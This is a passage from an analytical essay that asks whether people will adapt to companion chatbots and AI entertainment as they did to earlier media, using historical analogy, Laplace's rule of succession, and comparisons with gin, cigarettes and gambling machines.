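An analogy can also succeed when nobody knows the cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including color and a crooked path. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too, and he was right. But he treated the likeness as a reason to test the guess, and ended with "Let the experiment be made." Bartha separates analogies that make a conclusion probable from those that only show it deserves investigation. The history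 of media easily supports an analogy of the second kind. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's book on analogy, Easwaran remarks that people typically turn to analogy when they don't yet understand a subject well enough for a stronger kind of argument.

Historians have a more practical check. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May tried to stop American officials from rushing into decisions because of a precedent they half remembered. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, summarizes their main method. Officials first separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, and then list the likenesses and differences between the two situations. According to the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, May advised anyone who could not think of three of each to consult a historian. For radio serials and companion chatbots, the list might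 begin like this:

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| People use both at home in their free time | A serial was the same for everyone; a chatbot writes for one person |
| Familiar characters bring people back to both | An episode ended; a conversation need not |
| Both alarmed adults, mainly on behalf of children | A serial could not react to a listener; a chatbot answers |

This analogy passes May's test easily, but the list of likenesses and differences doesn't show which entries matter. None of the three likenesses explains why people adapted to radio, while each of the differences could affect how easily someone stops. Sorting the facts into known, unclear and presumed is more revealing. We know that alarm over radio faded. It is unclear whether radio harmed some children, and we only presume that whatever helped people adapt to radio will also protect chatbot users.

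Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change a presumption. A defender of the adaptation argument might say they would change their mind if companion users' hours kept rising for years and more and more users tried and failed to cut back.

### Which past cases to count

A forecaster can also treat a set of past cases, called the reference class, as trials and count the results. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns the count into a probability. If something happened in *s* of *n* past cases, the rule puts its chance of happening next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Laplace used it to calculate the chance that the sun would rise the next day.

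The rule treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before we see any cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of five successes in a row is *p*⁵, so after seeing five we should weight each rate by *p*⁵. The weighted average rate is the integral of *p*⁶ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of *p*⁵ over the same range, which is (1/7) ÷ (1/6), or 6/7.

Suppose people adapted to all five of the media examined so far: novels, radio, television, video games and the internet. The chance that they will adapt to the next one is then 6/7, or 86%. If two of the five count as failures, it falls to 4/7, or 57%.

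The number of failures depends on what "adapted" means. If it means that alarm faded, the internet is the only clear failure so far. If it means that people learned to control their use, no medium is a clear success, and nobody knows whether people did so with novels and radio.

The calculation also assumes that generative entertainment belongs in the same class. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it does, and that if it doesn't, the chance of adapting is 50%. The 86% then becomes 71% (0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.5), and the 57% becomes 54%. The 60% and 50% are invented, and someone who thinks responsive content is much more dangerous would choose lower numbers.

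Every case belongs to many classes with different records, and the rule doesn't specify which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it arise even when probability isn't defined as a frequency, though many philosophers see it as a difficulty only for that definition. So a defender of the rule can't avoid the problem by calling the 86% a personal degree of belief.

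The Belfer Center manifesto gives an example from foreign policy. An initial search for precedents for the Islamic State found 50 similarly brutal and fanatical groups, including the Bolsheviks. Which of these groups are instructive depends on whether an analyst cares more about revolutionary politics or religious belief in the end of the world.

The manifesto also shows that how often something happened in past cases need not determine a forecast. It describes 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, so Laplace's rule would put the chance of war between China and the United States at 13/18, or 72%. One of the manifesto's authors also compared their situation with Europe's in 1914 and found seven similarities and seven differences. The comparison raised his estimate of the risk, but he still thought war unlikely in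 the coming decade.

### What faded alarm can show

The record looks most favorable if fading alarm counts as success, but alarm can also fade over something harmful. Suppose alarm fades in 90% of harmless cases and 80% of harmful ones, as in the earlier example about contentment. Seeing alarm fade once then raises the probability that a medium is harmless from 50% to only 53%.

Even several faded panics together are weak evidence that absorbing media are harmless. With these figures, each one multiplies the odds of harmlessness by 9/8. If absorbing media were either all harmless or all harmful, and each case counted as independent evidence, five faded panics would raise the probability of harmlessness from 50% to only 64%.

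Persistent alarm is more informative. It is twice as likely with a harmful medium as with a harmless one (20% against 10%), so it halves the odds. If alarm faded over four media and persisted over the fifth, the probability would be about 44%, lower than it was before anyone looked at the record. Social media might be that fifth case, but alarm about television took about fifty years to fade, so it is too early to say.

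### The fears that people remember

When a fear proves right, people usually call it a public health problem instead of a panic. Suppose 20 new products cause alarm and ten of them are harmful. If people later call eight of those ten public health problems, the list of past panics will contain ten false alarms and two real dangers. Someone who consults the list will conclude that 83% of such fears are mistaken, when the true figure is 50%.

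A defender can avoid most of this problem by choosing the class in advance, for example every form of mass entertainment since 1700. It is hard to think of a medium that has been left off that list because its critics were right. But the choice of class still affects the result. Orben quotes Sidonie Gruenberg's 1935 list of earlier intrusions on the home that had frightened parents, which included the telephone and the car as well as films, comic strips and cheap paperbacks.

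Most of these seem harmless now, but cars have killed many people, and governments responded with driving tests, speed limits and seat belt laws. The parents were worried about losing control over what came into the home, so these deaths don't vindicate them. Lists of media panics reasonably leave out the car because it isn't a medium, but this also removes the entry with the worst record.

The five media are also not independent trials. Many children who listened to radio thrillers in 1941 grew up to be the parents who worried about television. Critics kept coming from the same professions, and pediatricians criticized both radio and television. Most of the evidence comes from a few countries that were becoming richer and better educated throughout, which may have helped people cope with whatever medium they had. Some of the cases overlap, since television's arrival ended the radio drama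 case and began the next one.

Statisticians have a rough correction for samples whose members resemble one another. If *r* is the correlation between cases, *n* cases count as about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five media would count as about 1.7 independent cases. If every case was a success, using 1.7 instead of five in Laplace's rule lowers the 86% to 73%.

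### Gin, cigarettes and gambling machines

The adaptation argument would be stronger if exposure to an absorbing pleasure usually and eventually protected people from it. A test of that has to include pleasures other than media.

Gin became cheap in England after Parliament loosened the rules on distilling, partly to replace French brandy. English spirits output rose from 527,000 gallons in 1684 to 2 million by 1714 and 7.16 million in 1742, according to figures from the legal database HeinOnline. History Today's *End of the Gin Craze* reports that in London's poorer districts, one house in four or five sold drams. People had plenty of time to get used to gin, but consumption kept growing, and Wigan Local History's *Gin* gives a figure of 8.5 million gallons for 1751.

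The reaction to gin had several marks of a moral panic. Borsay, in *Are there parallels between binge drinking and the 'Gin Crisis'*, thinks the media played a critical role in it, as they do in worries about drinking today. The campaigners' numbers were also unreliable. *Faith in Numbers* (2011) discusses a 1736 tract by the reformer Thomas Wilson, which relied on a figure of 400,000 people, more than half of London's population even in 1750. In the preface to the second edition, Wilson hinted that the true number might be half as large, but he left 400,000 in the text. Gin was nevertheless doing serious damage, so an inflated number, like Preston's for radio, is a poor guide to whether a danger exists.

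Parliament tried several times to curb the gin trade. The 1736 act required sellers to buy a £50 annual licence, but almost nobody did, and illegal sales flourished. Parliament passed another act in 1751, and consumption fell to 5.9 million gallons in 1752 and 2.1 million by 1760, according to Wigan Local History. Many historians have credited the 1751 act with the decline.

Warner, Her and colleagues (2001), in *Can legislation prevent debauchery?*, are more skeptical. They analyzed consumption from 1700 to 1771 alongside wages and taxes, and found that each of the three major gin acts worked only briefly before drinking rose again. The 1751 act succeeded "by accident rather than by design". Drinking also fell in the 1750s because poor harvests made grain expensive and the government temporarily banned distilling from it.

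Warner and colleagues also found that drinking declined only after large numbers of people had experienced its worst effects. This was a kind of adaptation, but it did not last. Gin drinking rose sharply again after Parliament cut the duty on spirits by nearly 40% in 1825.

People took longer to adapt to cigarettes. US government surveys found that about 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking and health, and about 12% did in 2022. Americans had been smoking cigarettes in large numbers for decades before 1965, so familiarity alone had not protected them. Smoking fell after researchers had shown that it causes lung cancer, and as governments raised taxes, restricted advertising and banned smoking indoors.

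Electronic gambling machines are a closer comparison, because the player takes no drug and plays alone on a screen that responds within seconds. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied these machines in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Regular players told Schüll that they played less to win than to stay in "the machine zone", a trance in which time and worries disappeared. In a small study of gamblers in treatment that the book cites, machine players had become addicted after about a year of regular play, compared with about three and a half years for other gamblers. This was true even of machine players who had earlier gambled in other ways without trouble, so that experience did not protect them.

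Gambling researchers have tested the adaptation argument more directly than media researchers have. *Access or adaptation?* (Storer, Abbott and Stubbs, 2009) combined 34 surveys of problem gambling from Australia and New Zealand since 1991. The rate of problem gambling was higher where there were more gambling machines per person, and it did not level off as machines became more common. But when the researchers held the number of machines constant, the rate fell over time. So people seem to adapt to a fixed supply of machines, though adding more can cancel the improvement.

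Zoglauer, Czernecka and colleagues (2022) summarize a review of 39 studies in which people gambled more where machines were closer and more numerous. Closeness had the stronger link with gambling disorder, which is worrying for entertainment that people carry in their pockets. But companies may put machines where people already like to gamble, so having machines nearby may not be what makes people gamble more.

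Vasiliadis, Jackson and colleagues (2022) report that surveys over several decades suggest problem gambling is more common in places with gambling machines. They also discuss Max Abbott's argument that individuals, communities and societies adapt. Abbott points to New Zealand, where the estimated rate of problem gambling fell over nine years while gambling losses rose substantially. James (2023), in *Causal inference methods in gambling research*, notes that studies disagree about which kinds of gambling are most strongly associated with addictive behavior, although the evidence is stronger for machines than for most other kinds.

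Suppose that gin, cigarettes and gambling machines count as cases in which exposure alone did not protect people. Adding them to five media counted as successes gives five successes out of eight, and Laplace's rule then puts the chance of success in the next case at 60%. If two of the media also count as failures, the chance falls to 40%. The rows below differ only in their assumptions about the same history.

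| Illustrative assumption | Chance that people adapt |
|---|---|
| Five successes in five media | 86% |
| The same, but the five are worth only 1.7 independent cases | 73% |
| The same as the first row, but with a 60% chance that the new medium belongs in the class | 71% |
| Five successes in eight cases | 60% |
| Three successes in five media | 57% |
| Three successes in eight cases | 40% |

### Whether customs can keep up

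Even if people always adapt in the end, products may change faster than people do. Paul Graham, an essayist and startup investor, sets out this worry in *The Acceleration of Addictiveness* (2010). He starts from the idea that technological progress makes things do more of what we want. This process gives us better solar cells, but it also turned opium into heroin, and Graham thinks it is speeding up. Societies do develop customs that act as "antibodies" to addictive things. Smoking went from something film stars did in publicity photographs to something people do in huddles outside office buildings. But that took about 100 years, and Graham sees no reason to expect customs to form faster as products improve faster.

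Graham expects that people will have to make up their own rules in the meantime and will look eccentric for doing so. He himself took long hikes and did without an iPhone. He also warns that something people already use can become addictive, as he thinks the internet did.

The argument depends on whether customs weaken a product's effect as fast as its pull on people grows. Suppose the pull doubles every ten years and customs halve its effect every twenty. After twenty years, the pull is four times as strong and customs have cut its effect in half, so people are twice as badly affected as at the start. If the pull took twenty years to double, they would be no worse off.

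Graham doesn't measure either speed, and he bases his estimate for customs on cigarettes alone. Cigarettes may also be an unusually slow case, since lung cancer takes decades to develop and tobacco companies disputed the evidence. People would notice much sooner if a chatbot kept teenagers up all night.

The evidence on how fast products improve is mixed. Video games seem to have improved enough to take up more of young men's time, but two months of better recommendations at Netflix raised viewing by less than half a percent. The gambling surveys come closest to measuring Graham's race between improving products and people's adaptation to them. They show that people adapted, but that new machines undid some of the progress.

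Customs may also spread faster than Graham suggests, because people can reuse old ones. For example, a family's ban on phones at dinner also covers chatbots on those phones. Governments, too, acted sooner on companion chatbots than on social media, though with no proven benefit so far.

Graham also thinks that legislators could restrict smoking only because customs had already changed, and that customs changed as people learned about the danger. If he is right, worry is part of how societies adapt, and predicting that people will adapt could make them less likely to do so by persuading them that they don't need to act.

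### How a defender can reply

A defender of the adaptation argument can object that drugs are a poor comparison for media. Alcohol and nicotine act directly on the brain and can kill, while novels aren't toxic and can teach people things. The objection is fair, and it rules out using the harm from alcohol or nicotine to estimate how much harm generative entertainment will do.

Gambling machines are harder to dismiss, but most of their harm comes from lost money, whereas a chatbot with a flat monthly fee mainly takes up time. The defender can add that if the class includes gin, it should also include harmless pleasures that once worried people, such as coffee. Enough cases like that would raise the percentages again.

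Gin, cigarettes and gambling machines are counterexamples to the general claim that people become safe from something simply by living with it for a long time. Anyone who thinks media are an exception needs to explain why, which means saying what made people adapt to earlier media.

Defenders also point out that critics have always insisted that this time is different. Gruenberg thought radio was worse than anything before it because parents could not lock it out. If critics say this about every new medium, their saying it about AI is almost no evidence that AI is different. But their habit of saying it doesn't show that AI is the same as radio, either. Some differences between media have been real. Radio and television, for example, seem to have had opposite effects on American voting.

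The phrase is also the title of a book, *This Time Is Different*, by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. According to the Belfer Center manifesto, the book draws on a database of 350 financial crises over eight centuries. Reinhart and Rogoff used those crises to predict, correctly, that the American economy would recover slowly after 2008, while others expected a quick rebound. In finance, people who say this time is different are usually optimists, and the historical record supports the pessimists. So the phrase can't settle the argument about AI for either side. The adaptation argument also rests on only five cases, compared with Reinhart and Rogoff's 350.

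The defender's best reply is that predictions of mass capture, such as Preston's about radio and the German critics' about novels, have a terrible record. Compared with what these forecasts predicted, people have adapted successfully to all five media, including social media so far. This is a strong reason to doubt predictions that most children will spend 12 hours a day watching AI video.

Five cases are too few to show that mass capture is very unlikely. If it happened with none of the five, Laplace's rule puts the chance that it will happen with the next medium at 1/7, or 14%. Getting that figure down to 1% would take 98 media in a row without mass capture. Someone who thinks the real risk is far below 14% may well be right, but has to rely on direct evidence, such as the trial in which most people stopped using Replika once they were free to.
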